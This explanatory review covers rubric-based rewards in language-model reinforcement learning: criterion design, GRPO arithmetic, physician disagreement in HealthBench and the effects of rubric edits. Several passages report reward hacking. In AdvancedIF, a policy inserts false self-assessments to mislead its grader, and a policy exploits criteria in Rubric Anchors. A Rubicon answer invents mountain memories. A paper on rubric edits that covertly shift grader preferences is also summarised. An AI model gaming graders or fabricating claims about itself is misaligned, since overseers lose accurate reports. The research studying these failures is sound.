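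The last two are usable because a grader can settle each by reading the answer. In *QUBRIC*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) call such criteria constitutive, meaning that the criterion's text contains the knowledge needed to apply it. Their example is "the response explains that water expands when freezing due to hydrogen bonding". They call a criterion presupposing if it leaves that knowledge to the grader, and treat the difference as a matter of degree. A constitutive criterion makes the grader's job easier but puts more responsibility on whoever writes it. If the writer gets the chemistry wrong, a grader who applies the criterion correctly will reward the mistake.

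Splitting a criterion into single claims can also go too far. "Recommends small-claims court if the landlord ignores a written demand" could become "mentions small-claims court" and "mentions a written demand", but an answer that told the tenant to sue first and write later would meet both. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) lists "maximum viable atomicity" among the design choices that affect reward quality.

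A criterion should also fit the question, as the weak results of general criteria in *Rubrics as Rewards* suggest. *RubricRAG* (2026) reports a similar result for grading alone, where criteria that people wrote for each question identified good answers better than coarser criteria did.

Finally, the policy's answers have to differ on the criterion, since GRPO learns only from differences within a group. If each of $G$ answers meets a criterion independently with probability $p$, the chance that the group contains both verdicts is

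$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

If half of the policy's answers meet a criterion, a sample of 16 will almost certainly include both answers that meet it and answers that don't. If 95% of answers meet it, the chance of getting both falls to 56%, and at 99% it is 15%. So "Recommends seeing a doctor" might be useful for a very weak policy and nearly useless for a better one. An author can't tell which by reading the criterion and has to test it on the policy's answers.

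*RAR^2* (2026) keeps only the criteria that a grader judges consistently and that distinguish between the current answers. Compared with ordinary rubric rewards, this improved two Qwen policies by an average of 3.1% and 3.7% on three benchmarks. The gains are modest, but they come from removing criteria rather than writing new ones.

### What physicians agree on

HealthBench has 5,000 clinical conversations, with an average of about ten criteria each. Some criteria are specific to one conversation, while 34 broader ones, called consensus criteria, apply to many. OpenAI asked physicians to judge whether answers met these 34 criteria, which makes it possible to see how consistently experts apply the same wording.

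*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyses 60,896 judgements by 186 of the project's 262 physicians. Between two and five physicians judged each of 29,511 cases, and each case consisted of a conversation, an answer and a criterion. They disagreed on only 22.5% of the cases, but 77% of all verdicts were "met", so two physicians answering at random in those proportions would agree about 65% of the time. With the same correction for chance used for InstructGPT's labellers, agreement is roughly 0.38, slightly lower than theirs.

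Model graders agree with physicians about as well as physicians agree with one another. GPT-4.1, the original HealthBench grader, has a macro F1 of 0.709 against the physicians. Macro F1 averages one score for "met" verdicts and another for "not met", so a grader that always answered "met" would get about 0.44. On a subset of 52 cases, *JHealthBench-L* (2026) reports scores of 0.667 to 0.674 for graders and 0.728 for physicians judged against one another. Because physicians disagree with one another, a developer who wanted a grader to score 0.9 on these criteria would first have to decide which physicians it should agree with.

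Rewording the consensus criteria would probably settle few of the disputes. Borgohain and Mariathas found that the criterion a physician applied explained 15.8% of the variation in verdicts, but at most 6.9% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed. Differences in physicians' strictness explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. Most of the variation was specific to the case. However, their analysis covers only the 34 broad criteria, most of which call for a value judgement, so it doesn't show how often physicians would disagree about a criterion as plain as "Tells the user to call emergency services now".

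The odds of disagreement were about 2.5 times as high when the conversation lacked important context or was ambiguously worded, which an author could fix. Real medical uncertainty had no such effect. These flaws accounted for only about 3% of the variation, but the finding suggests that some of the disagreement comes from how the questions are written.

Agreement also depends on which model's answers the experts read. *ClinConsensus* (2026) compared two groups of physicians, 135 in all, on 11 models' answers to Chinese medical cases. Agreement was low on about 6% of the cases for the three models with the highest agreement, and on more than 28% for Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. A developer who tests a rubric on one model's answers therefore can't assume it will work as well on another's, or on the same model's answers after training.

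Changing the grader can also cause problems, because a new grader may be more lenient on some types of criteria and stricter on others. *MeditronFO* (2026) reports that Gemma-4-31B was more lenient than GPT-4.1 on HealthBench's conversation-specific criteria but stricter on the consensus criteria. A developer who switched between these graders would therefore change the effective balance between the two types without editing the rubric.

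Expert writing is expensive, and some companies sell it. Mehta and colleagues recommend expert-written rubrics for both testing and training models. They work at Surge AI, which has a commercial interest in that recommendation because it sells human-made training data to AI developers. Gunjal and colleagues work at Scale AI, which is in the same business, but their results are less favorable to it.

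### Can a model replace the expert?

Gunjal and colleagues trained policies on HealthBench questions using rubrics from three sources. The policy trained with rubrics that a model wrote from reference answers scored 35.9%, and the one trained with physicians' rubrics scored 34.8%. Rubrics that a model wrote without a reference answer led to a score of 32.0%, hardly better than giving the grader the reference answer and no rubric.

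The 1.1-point lead over the physicians is too small to show that the model writes better criteria. If we guess that scores on individual questions have a standard deviation of 30 points, the difference between two averages over the test's 1,000 questions has a standard error of about 1.3 points. Scores would also vary between training runs, and the comparison includes only one score for each method. The 3.9-point gain from the reference answer is about three standard errors, so it is more convincing.

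In another experiment in the same paper, six models wrote rubrics without reference answers, and the policies trained on them scored between 31.1% and 34.2%. GPT-4o's rubrics did best, but those from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model beat those from the 32-billion-parameter version by 0.8 points. The smaller model is unlikely to be the better rubric writer, so a difference of about a point is probably noise here.

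The policy trained on the physicians' rubrics did no better than the policy trained on the model's rubrics. This is still somewhat surprising, because the same group of physicians wrote the criteria used to score the test, so their rubrics were the training material most similar to it.

But the model had expert help when it wrote criteria from HealthBench's ideal answers, which clinicians had vetted. The comparison is therefore between two ways of using experts, and it suggests that a developer can ask them for good answers instead of criteria. That may be cheaper, since doctors are used to answering patients and few have written rubrics. The model wrote worse rubrics when it had no expert's answer to work from, which would be the situation in a field without reliable answers.

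### Criteria from better and worse answers

A pair of answers of unequal quality can show both what a good answer contains and how ordinary answers go wrong, while a reference answer shows only the first. *OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gave a model a question with a preferred and a rejected answer, and asked it for criteria that explained the preference. Some of these criteria are hard rules, which restate explicit requirements in the question, and others are principles, which describe broader qualities such as sound reasoning.

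The researchers then had the same model use each rubric to compare the two answers, and discarded the rubric if the model chose the wrong one. This test removes criteria that favour the worse answer, but not criteria that favour the better answer for a bad reason. For the medical and science questions, the preferences came from reward models, not people. If those reward models gave long answers higher scores, a reasonable-looking criterion such as "explores the mechanism in depth" would pass the test and preserve that bias.

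Liu and colleagues used the surviving rubrics to train two 8-billion-parameter models, one to write rubrics and one to apply them. Together the models chose the better answer 70.1% of the time on average across a set of benchmarks, compared with 61.7% for the best reward model of similar size. The same base model scored 57.7% when the researchers only prompted it to write and apply a rubric, so most of the improvement came from training on the filtered examples.

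Rubrics don't always help a judge choose between answers. In the same tests, one commercial model wrote the rubrics and another judged the answers. Their average accuracy was 71.3% with rubrics, compared with 64.9% when the judge worked without them. On easy chat comparisons, though, rubrics reduced accuracy from 89.6% to 79.6%. A list of criteria may distract a grader from a difference that is obvious on first reading.

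Models can write far more criteria than any group of experts. *RubricHub* (2026) contains about 110,000 questions with rubrics, covering science, medicine, writing, chat and instruction following. The rubrics for writing and medicine average over 30 criteria per question. Grading 16 answers against 30 criteria takes 480 verdicts, four times as many as in *Rubrics as Rewards*.

A longer rubric is not necessarily more complete. Three criteria that each have a weight of 1 and cover nearly the same point act like a single criterion with a weight of 3, even though nobody decided that the point deserves that much. *Rubricon* (2026) lists typical faults of carelessly generated rubrics: they omit relevant dimensions, and they include criteria that are generic, combine separate points, or don't match what the user wanted. Omissions are harder to notice in a list of 30 criteria than in a list of five.

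### Rewriting the question as well

Some questions are too broad for a good rubric. Zhang and colleagues point out that "explain machine learning" has so many acceptable answers that no list could cover them, so the rubric's author ends up writing vague criteria. Their solution, developed mostly at Amazon, is to change the question before writing the rubric.

Simply asking a model to make a question more specific doesn't work well, because the model tends to invent details, such as a nonexistent guideline or glossary, and ask about those. The rubric then rewards the policy for refusing to answer, since the question has no correct answer.

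To prevent this, Zhang and colleagues first extract the main points from four strong models' answers. A model picks one or two of them and writes a realistic scenario in which a good answer has to reach them by reasoning. Another check discards scenarios that give the answer away or contradict themselves. The deposit question might become: "Landlords here have 30 days to return a deposit. A tenant moved out 40 days ago and has had no reply to a written demand. What should the tenant do next? Answer in two or three sentences." This version states the legal deadline, so the grader doesn't need to look it up, and a rubric can reasonably require the answer to suggest small-claims court.

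A model compares a strong model's answer with the policy's own and turns what the policy missed into criteria. The researchers keep only questions that the policy passes 20% to 50% of the time before training. If answers met a criterion at those rates, a group of eight would include both passes and failures 83% to 99% of the time.

The table shows scores on two parts of ArenaHard (a test of difficult requests) and the average score on three tests of legal, moral and narrative reasoning.

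| Training | Hard prompts | Creative writing | Reasoning tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 71.0 | 51.6 | 56.4 |
| Rubrics for the original questions | 68.6 | 51.2 | 58.1 |
| Rubrics for the rewritten questions | 76.5 | 58.9 | 62.7 |

Training with rubrics for the original questions made the policy slightly worse on ArenaHard, which strongly supports the idea that some questions can't produce a useful reward. The reasoning scores come from single runs, but the 4.6-point gap is large enough to take seriously. However, the policy trained with this method scored 1.7 points lower than the starting model on IFEval, which tests how well models follow strict formatting instructions.

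In a separate experiment with a shopping assistant, question-specific criteria raised a helpfulness score to 67.6, compared with 58.7 for general criteria. But they also led the policy to recommend duplicates and invent product IDs. Adding the general criteria largely fixed both problems with almost no loss of helpfulness. For ordinary instructions, Zhang and colleagues give 30% of the weight to general criteria and 70% to question-specific ones.

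### Telling excellent answers from good ones

A rubric can be right about most answers and still train a mediocre policy. The training objective, which subtracts a drift penalty from the reward, has a known best solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

An answer's probability under the ideal trained policy $\pi^*$ is its probability under the starting model multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. With $\beta = 0.1$, if one answer scores 0.2 higher than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows by a factor of about 7.4.

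Suppose a starting model writes poor answers 45% of the time, mediocre ones 45%, good ones 9% and excellent ones 1%, and that a perfect rubric would score these 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.0. The table shows the policy that training would ideally produce with this rubric and with two flawed ones. The first flawed rubric gives poor answers the same 0.4 as mediocre ones, and the second gives excellent answers the same 0.8 as good ones.

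| Quality | Before training | Perfect rubric | Can't tell poor from mediocre | Can't tell good from excellent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 45% | 1% | 5% | 1% |
| Mediocre | 45% | 5% | 5% | 8% |
| Good | 9% | 52% | 50% | 82% |
| Excellent | 1% | 43% | 41% | 9% |

Scoring errors matter most among high-scoring answers, because training moves the policy towards them. Failing to recognise excellent answers removes most of the benefit at the top, even though only 1% of the starting model's answers are affected. The same failure with poor answers does very little harm, although it affects almost half of what that model writes. If the rubric ranked good answers above excellent ones, training would discourage the best work.

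The same thing happens under GRPO without a drift penalty. As the policy improves, its groups contain fewer poor answers, and criteria that only catch poor answers score every answer the same. Comparing a good answer with a bad one mostly produces criteria of this kind. Writing criteria that separate strong answers requires comparing two of them and saying what makes one better, which is much harder and may need an expert. *Rubricon* notes that much of the existing research doesn't test how well a model's rubrics score answers from later, stronger models.

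### Fitting rubrics to expert writing

In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues at Meta (2026) found a case where the usual rubrics ranked model-written text above better published writing. They removed a section, such as the introduction, from published computer-science papers, asked models to write a replacement of about the same length, and had graders compare it with the original. The graders, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6, preferred the model's version in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on which model wrote and which judged.

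Rubrics made this worse. When GPT-5.6 generated instructions for writing a rubric for each section, the model's version of the section scored higher than the human author's every time. The rubrics were mostly long lists of claims, methods and results for the section to mention. A model that summarized the whole paper in its introduction did well, while the human author lost points for deliberately leaving things out. The criteria were specific and easy to check, as criteria usually should be, but they measured how much a section covered and not how well the writer chose what to include.

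Li and colleagues corrected this by assuming that the experts had written the better text and looking for rubrics that scored it higher. A model revised the general instructions for generating rubrics, rather than individual rubrics, after seeing how the human-written and model-written sections had scored and where the rubrics had failed. It had to widen the gap between their scores for reasons of "genuine quality" and keep the instructions short, so it couldn't just add requirements.

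The experiment used 52 sections, from eight papers for revising the instructions and five for checking the result. On the five checking papers, the average human score was 4.2 points below the model's at the start and 2.76 points above it at the best iteration. The revised instructions produced fewer criteria, which rewarded economy and keeping to the section's purpose. The criteria also varied little between papers. Question-specific rubrics did better in medicine, where answers need particular facts, but the qualities that make a good introduction vary less.

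One test suggests that the rubrics measure writing quality and don't merely detect human authorship. The score gap between people and GPT-5.6 was 1.39 points for high-quality human papers but only 0.37 for low-quality ones. A rubric that detected only human authorship should have favoured both about equally.

The researchers then trained Qwen3.5-27B with GRPO, using the new rubrics as the reward. The scores below come from a grader not used in training, on a scale where the human original gets 10.

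| Task | Before training | After training | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sections of papers | 8.1 | 9.6 | 9.4 |
| Continuing a story | 2.8 | 8.2 | 6.8 |
| Sections of Wikipedia articles | 2.7 | 4.0 | 8.9 |

A relatively small model scored higher than Claude 5.5 Opus on papers and Claude 5 Opus on stories, but it had trained against this kind of rubric and the other models had not. To guard against this advantage on papers, the researchers reported the lowest score from three successive sets of rubrics, the last of which they hadn't used in training. They attribute the weak Wikipedia result partly to the grader that supplied the training reward.

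People also compared the trained model's writing with the untrained model's, without knowing which was which. They preferred the trained model 16 times to 2 on papers and 19 times to 1 on stories. Results this lopsided are very unlikely to be luck, even with only 38 judgements. But the judges were the researchers, who read sections of their own papers and knew what their rubrics rewarded. They also compared the trained model only with the untrained one, so the test doesn't show that the trained model writes as well as the experts, or better than other models.

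The story-writing policy's average sentence also grew from 13 words to 27, which the rubrics didn't penalise. The human authors averaged 17. Li and colleagues added to the reward a short program that compared countable features, such as sentence length and punctuation, with those of the human text. The average sentence fell to 20 words, and the rubric score stayed at 8.2.

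## What changes in the model when the rubric is edited

The check on sentence length worked as Li and colleagues intended, but many edits don't go as planned. Rewording a criterion changes what users see only if it changes the grader's verdicts, the new verdicts change how the policy's sampled answers compare with one another, and the resulting updates change what the policy writes. The edit can fail at any of these steps, or have an effect its author didn't want.

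### From new wording to a new gradient

The chest-pain rubric gives 1.0 point for telling the user to call emergency services, 0.7 for naming danger signs, 0.3 for explaining causes and 0.8 for not asserting a diagnosis. Of the four sampled answers, B scored highest even though it asserts an unsupported diagnosis. Suppose a doctor reads B and asks for a change to the rubric. The table shows the advantages after each of several possible edits, applied separately to the original rubric.

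| Edit | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.48 | +0.77 | +0.48 | −1.72 |
| Add a criterion that all four answers meet | +0.48 | +0.77 | +0.48 | −1.72 |
| Raise the weight on avoiding a diagnosis to 0.9 | +0.53 | +0.67 | +0.53 | −1.73 |
| Raise the same weight to 1.5 | +0.75 | +0.19 | +0.75 | −1.69 |
| Reword "names danger signs" so that C fails it | +0.75 | +1.05 | −0.30 | −1.50 |
| Give no reward without emergency services | +0.89 | +1.10 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

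A weight of 0.9 has very little effect. The ranking stays the same until the weight passes 1.0, so B remains the most strongly reinforced answer. If the developer were training with DPO on pairs of these answers, the edit would have no effect, because the same answer would win each pair.

At a weight of 1.5, the doctor's request takes effect, and B falls from first to third. But C, which never mentions emergency services, now ties for first with A. The average advantage of the two answers that give the emergency advice falls by about a quarter, from 0.62 to 0.47, although nobody edited that criterion. This happens because the larger weight spreads the rewards further apart and GRPO divides by that spread, so every other criterion counts for less.

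Leaving out the division makes it easier to see what a weight does. If the author raises a criterion's weight by $\delta$, the distance between answer $i$'s reward and the group's mean changes by

$$\delta\,(c_i - \bar{c})$$

where $c_i$ is the answer's verdict on the criterion, 1 or 0, and $\bar{c}$ is the share of the group that meets it. Here $\delta$ is 0.7 and half the answers meet the criterion, so A and C gain 0.35 while B and D lose 0.35. The change is largest overall when half the answers meet the criterion, and zero when all or none do, however large $\delta$ is.

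A new criterion can be hard to teach if the policy rarely meets it. Suppose the criterion is "Asks when the pain started" and only one answer in a hundred asks this. Most groups of 16 answers will then contain none that meet it. One remedy is to fine-tune the policy on examples first, so that it already shows some of the desired behaviour. Mu and colleagues did this with model-written ideal answers before training on their rules. When they skipped this step, the policy was still safe but refused more harmless requests.

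The last two edits in the table make training discourage C without changing any weight in the rubric. Suppose C only tells the user to watch for "worrying symptoms". If the criterion is rewritten to require a mention of sweating, breathlessness or pain spreading to the arm or jaw, C loses 0.7 points. Making the emergency advice mandatory discourages C more strongly. Both edits also reinforce B more than before, so a doctor who made them out of worry about the diagnosis would have made that problem worse.

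### Which parts of a rubric make a difference?

In their July 2025 preprint, Gunjal and colleagues changed the content of their rubrics and retrained the policy each time. They trained on about 3,500 HealthBench questions and tested each policy on others. The grader read the whole rubric and gave each answer one overall rating.

| Rubric used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| The same generic criteria for every question | 0.290 |
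| Essential criteria only | 0.356 |
| All criteria, without weights | 0.376 |
| All criteria except pitfalls | 0.384 |
| Full rubric | 0.372 |

Replacing generic criteria with the essential ones for each question gained almost seven points, but adding pitfalls and weights brought no visible benefit. The full rubric, which included them, came third, but its deficit of about one point is small enough to be noise, so the experiment doesn't show that they do harm.

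Gunjal and colleagues suggest that a model can't easily write useful pitfall criteria, because it would have to predict which mistakes the policy will make. A criterion based on a wrong prediction is useless, because every answer avoids the listed mistake.

The result on weights is harder to apply elsewhere. The weights here were importance labels in the grader's prompt, and a grader that knows some medicine can often tell which criteria matter without them. In a weighted sum, the grader's opinion of importance has no influence, so removing the weights could change how the answers rank.

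Other figures in the preprint suggest that training is more sensitive to the rubric's content with a weighted sum than with an overall rating. With a weighted sum, policies trained on medical questions scored 0.256 using rubrics from OpenAI's o3-mini and 0.298 using rubrics from GPT-4o. With an overall rating, the scores were 0.311 and 0.319. If this difference isn't mostly noise, a grader giving overall ratings makes up for some of a rubric's faults, and presumably also weakens the effect of some deliberate changes to the rubric.

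### Adding criteria against observed tricks

A rubric writer who has read the policy's answers doesn't have to predict its mistakes. In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's Llama 4 Maverick to follow complicated instructions, using a fine-tuned grader to check each answer against a rubric. Early in the project, the policy began adding remarks such as "all instructions are followed" to its answers, which sometimes misled the grader.

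The researchers added two criteria to every rubric. One requires an answer free of oddities such as long self-evaluation. The other requires a complete answer whose last sentence doesn't break off. They report that these additions "fully address" the problem, and that the self-praise or excessive length came back when they removed the criteria. But they judged this by reading answers, and they give no count of how often these behaviors appeared with and without the criteria.

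These two criteria would have looked pointless at the start of the project. Almost no ordinary answer contains a paragraph praising the answer itself, so nearly every answer would have met the first criterion. It became informative once the policy started adding such paragraphs to some answers and not others. When the policy stops adding them, the criterion once again has no effect on the advantages, but deleting it would be a mistake, because it will penalise the first answer in which the self-praise returns.

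Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, used a similar remedy on a larger scale. They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model with a bank of over 10,000 rubrics written by people, models or both. In the first training runs, the policy quickly learned to exploit particular criteria. The researchers collected the answers with suspiciously high rewards, sorted the tricks into types, and wrote a separate rubric to detect them. An answer that fails a critical check like this can lose the points it earned on other criteria.

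Huang and colleagues say that the new rubric prevented sudden jumps in reward and let them train for longer. Both projects made these edits by hand between runs or stages, which is slower than the automatic revision some researchers now use during training. But the delay gives people time to read the answers and decide whether a high score comes from a trick or from good work.

### Changing how the verdicts combine

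He and colleagues also kept their criteria and changed only how verdicts become a reward. They compared a reward of 1 for meeting every criterion and 0 otherwise with a fractional reward equal to the share of criteria met, and with the average of the two. The figures are percentages of test answers that met every criterion:

| Reward | Complex requests | Earlier turns of a conversation | System instructions | Published average |
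|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 60.7 | 51.0 | 42.4 | 51.4 |
| All or nothing | 66.4 | 56.4 | 51.5 | 58.1 |
| Fractional | 49.8 | 64.4 | 46.5 | 53.6 |
| Average of the two | 55.7 | 53.3 | 49.5 | 55.7 |

The strict reward has the best average by a clear margin, but the other two rows may contain errors. The three scores in the last row average 52.8, not 55.7. Swapping the first two scores in the fractional row would make it follow the same pattern as the rows above it. If the printed scores are right, partial credit made the policy 11 points worse at complex requests and 13 points better at remembering earlier instructions, which is a strange result for a change in aggregation.

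The comparison also favours the strict reward, because the test counts an answer as correct only if it meets every criterion. Under the fractional reward, an answer that meets nine of ten criteria scores 0.9 in training and 0 on the test. He and colleagues acknowledge that the strict reward matches the test, and add that the fractional reward may pass on more of the grader's mistakes.

Llama 4 Maverick met every criterion on about half of the test prompts before training, so most groups probably contained both successes and failures, unless the training prompts were much harder. Partial credit could easily work better for a weaker policy that scored only zeros.

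*Direct Reasoning Optimization* (2025) describes another way to make criteria mandatory. It uses rubrics only as a gate, which discards a whole group of answers when all of them fail basic requirements. A separate reward ranks the answers in the remaining groups. Merging rubric scores into the reward instead made results worse on both medical questions and a text-revision task, where the policy learned to leave the text unrevised. Applied to the chest-pain question, this kind of gate would skip a group in which no answer mentions emergency services, but it wouldn't penalise C for omitting them in a group where A and B mention them.

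### Editing for style

Huang and colleagues also used rubrics to change how their model, Rubicon-preview, sounds. One rubric describes a "plain narrative" style and scores the voice, the ideas and the language from 1 to 5 each. It favours short sentences, concrete detail and restrained emotion, and penalises clichés and anything that reads as "AI-speak" or preaching.

Rubicon-preview improved on the Qwen model it started from, scoring 81.9 rather than 77.8 on a creative-writing test and 79.6 rather than 73.4 on a test of emotional intelligence. These gains came from the whole training programme, so they don't show how much any single style rubric contributed.

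One sample answer suggests that a style rubric can encourage a model to invent experiences. Asked when in its life it had felt most alive, the model described a moment in the mountains when "the alpine wind ceased its whisper". The rubric rewards specific sensory detail and wisdom drawn from lived experience, and it puts authentic style above technical correctness. A language model has no memories of being in the mountains, so the easiest way to score well is to make one up. This answer would have violated DeepMind's rules for Sparrow, which forbid the chatbot to claim a body.

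Edits for style can also conflict with edits for instruction-following. When Huang and colleagues trained on strict instructions and open-ended creative tasks together, overall performance often fell, which they call a "seesaw effect". They responded by training first on instructions and then on creative work, and describe this as a practical compromise, not a solution. Some conflict remained, as the model's score on IFEval, the test of checkable instructions, fell from 83.6 to 81.7, though its scores on two other instruction tests rose. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), which proposes a rival method, also reports that the model scored lower than its starting version on IFEval and on a similar test, IFBench.

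A similar conflict can appear within one rubric. Zhang and colleagues trained a policy on rubrics for unrewritten questions. Its pass rate on criteria about reasoning rose by 91 percentage points, but its pass rate on criteria that set limits, such as things an answer must not do, fell by 30. Its answers grew 56% longer and contained more than twice as much hedging. Criteria that require content reward longer answers, which have more chances to break a limit.

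Zhang and colleagues found less conflict after rewriting the questions and giving content criteria three times the weight of format criteria. The criteria the resulting policy learned averaged a weight of 2.35, compared with 1.65 for those it didn't learn. This fits the idea that weights steer learning, but the researchers also changed the questions, and content criteria may have been easier to learn. A cleaner experiment would swap the weights and keep everything else the same.

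### What an edit costs

The cost of an edit depends mainly on how many steps separate the rubric from the reward.

| Who applies the rubric | Work needed after an edit |
|---|---|
| Labellers who compare answers | Brief the labellers, collect new comparisons, train a new reward model, train the policy |
| A grader that compares answers | Generate new comparisons, train a new reward model, train the policy |
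| A grader that scores answers during training | Train the policy |

Human labels are by far the most expensive part. Anthropic used its first constitution to generate 182,831 harmlessness comparisons. At Lambert's estimated prices, replacing them after a change in the principles would cost less than $2,000 with a model grader and at least $180,000 with human graders. When OpenAI changed its priorities for InstructGPT, it applied the new ones only to the final evaluations, not to the training comparisons it had already paid for.

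Delay can matter as much as money. Mu and colleagues describe weekly audits of labellers' work, followed by new instructions and more examples. They had to keep explaining, for instance, what they meant when they asked labellers for "diverse" answers. Often nobody notices a fault in the labels until the policy has finished training, and by then some of the data may be useless.

The researchers also tested whether rules could correct for outdated labels. One of their reward models had learned from old safety data, and the policy trained on it never refused in the style that current guidelines required. When they kept this reward model and added the rule-based reward to it, about 75% of refusals had the right style, and the policy was also safer and refused fewer harmless requests. A developer in this position can postpone relabelling, but the old preferences remain in the total reward and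 the new rules have to outweigh them.

When the rubric is used directly in the reward, each new training run after an edit needs new verdicts, because the policy writes different answers. At about 120 verdicts per question, a weighted sum needs 2.4 million verdicts for one pass over 20,000 questions. The developer must also decide whether to start over or continue from the trained policy. Continuing takes less compute, but that policy already has the habits it learned under the old rubric. Deleting a criterion removes the reward for a habit without penalizing it, so the habit may persist unless another part of the reward discourages it.

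### When the effect spreads

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a reward that gave released models an unwanted habit. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and later models used it even more. ChatGPT then had an optional "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of answers but 66.7% of the uses of "goblin". Its rate per answer was roughly 80 times that of ChatGPT's other answers.

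To find the cause, OpenAI compared answers produced during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same tasks that didn't. A reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the answers with those words higher, in 76.2% of the datasets audited. OpenAI published the personality's prompt, which calls for "playful use of language", but not the scorer's instructions, so outsiders can't tell which words in those instructions, if any, led to the higher scores.

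The reward applied only with the Nerdy prompt, but during training the model also mentioned the creatures more often without it, at nearly the same relative rate of increase. Reinforcement learning changes parameters that the model uses for every prompt, so a habit rewarded under one prompt can appear under others. Developers also reuse a model's answers as examples for later fine-tuning. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

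To correct this, OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and it showed the habit even though it never had a Nerdy setting. OpenAI had to add an instruction against mentioning the creatures to the prompt for Codex, its coding tool.

*Rubrics as an Attack Surface* (Ding, Pang and colleagues, 2026) studied rubric edits that leave a grader's accuracy on a benchmark about the same but shift its preferences on other material. Policies trained on the shifted preferences inherited the change. In head-to-head comparisons, they usually lost to policies trained with the original rubric, even on questions like those in the benchmark.

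In one example, a revised rubric favoured shorter answers, and a policy trained on judgments made with it gave one-word replies to questions that needed a brief explanation. Proofreading wouldn't necessarily have caught the problem, since human and model reviewers generally preferred the revised rubrics when they compared them with the originals. A majority vote among several graders only slightly reduced the shift caused by the edits, and testing on a second benchmark helped only in some cases.

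### Testing an edit before a full run

The easiest way to test an edit is to score a fixed set of questions and sampled answers under both versions of the rubric and compare the scores. If the edit changes only a weight in a weighted sum, the old verdicts are still valid and the new scores are quick to calculate. If it rewords one criterion and the grader judges criteria separately, only that criterion needs new verdicts. A grader that gives one overall rating has to grade every answer again.

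*RUBAS* (2026), a paper on training safer AI agents, scored the same attempts on 200 training examples with rubrics from three models and with a version that people had revised. The human version was generally stricter, which suggests that the revisers mostly tightened criteria that were too lenient or too vague. The human revision changed the scores about as much as having GPT-5.1 write its rubrics again. GPT-5.1's rubrics differed from the human version by 0.115 on the paper's weighted measure of average error, and from one another by 0.120 on a similar measure when it wrote them five times.

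The average difference in scores can mislead, because a stricter rubric that lowers every answer's score by the same amount leaves GRPO's advantages unchanged. Counting the pairs of answers whose order reverses is more useful. In the chest-pain example, raising the weight on avoiding a diagnosis to 0.9 reverses none of the six pairs, while raising it to 1.5 reverses two, putting A and C above B. Someone should then read the reversed pairs, starting with those that include the best answers in each group, because *Chasing the Tail* traces over-optimisation mainly to errors in scoring the best answers.

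A fixed set of responses contains only what the policy writes now, so it would not have included the self-praise that He and colleagues found, which the policy learned during training. The set also needs questions the edit wasn't meant to affect. Ding and colleagues recommend testing across more subjects and auditing individual cases rather than relying on one benchmark score.

After training, the policy should also be tested outside the target area. Surge AI reports that a small Qwen model's pass rate on held-out rubrics rose from 57.9% to 73.4% after training on about 1,000 expert-written examples. A policy that had learned to exploit the grader would also pass this kind of test, and the company points out that the test can't show whether the gain transfers, since the held-out rubrics have the same authors, task templates and grader as the training data.

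Mu and colleagues ran four general tests of knowledge and reasoning and found no clear loss from their safety rules. By contrast, Rubicon-preview's score fell from 63.8 to 59.4 on a coding test and from 63.0 to 60.4 on difficult science questions, although *Rubicon Preview*, the developers' summary that reports these scores, claims that the model kept its core abilities "without degradation". The model gained four points on the 2024 AIME mathematics exams, but those have only 30 problems, so the gain is little more than one extra correct answer.

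Finally, a small training run can expose habits that don't appear in any stored answer. Huang and colleagues tested the effect of each set of rubrics before adding it to their main training. *Autorubric* (2026) used a small run, training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 320 prompts from AdvancedIF and testing it on the other 81. The average rubric score rose from 0.756 to 0.795, and answers became 33% shorter. The score on the training prompts peaked in the third pass through the data and then declined, so a longer run would not have been better.

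To test an edit this way, a developer would train one policy on each version of the rubric from the same starting point, since a single run can't separate the effect of the edit from the effect of training. *Autorubric* reported a gain that was only just statistically significant, measured on the same 81 prompts used to choose the best checkpoint. Policies trained on two versions of a rubric will often differ by less than that, so a run of this size is more likely to reveal a large change in behaviour, such as answers becoming a third shorter, than a slight improvement in quality.

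## Revising the rubric while the model trains

A rubric can become less useful as the policy improves. Once all 16 sampled answers meet every criterion in the chest-pain rubric, the policy learns nothing more from that question, even if some answers leave the urgent advice until the fourth paragraph. The policy can also develop faults that no criterion covers, like Llama 4 Maverick's self-praise, which researchers corrected by hand. Several research groups now have a model revise the criteria during training, or search them for gaps just before training starts.

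### People change their criteria as they read

People also find it hard to settle their criteria in advance. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, watched nine people who use language models at work. Participants received 100 tweets and a prompt telling GPT-3.5 Turbo to pick out up to three well-known people or things in each. They had up to 40 minutes to build automatic checks for the results. A tool suggested criteria, the participants marked some outputs as good or bad, and the tool looked for checks that matched their marks.

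Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them first required every extracted item to be a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs they wanted to require only that most were. Another participant, unsure how to treat hashtags, said "it's hard to know until you see it." Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift, in which people need criteria to grade outputs but work out those criteria partly by grading.

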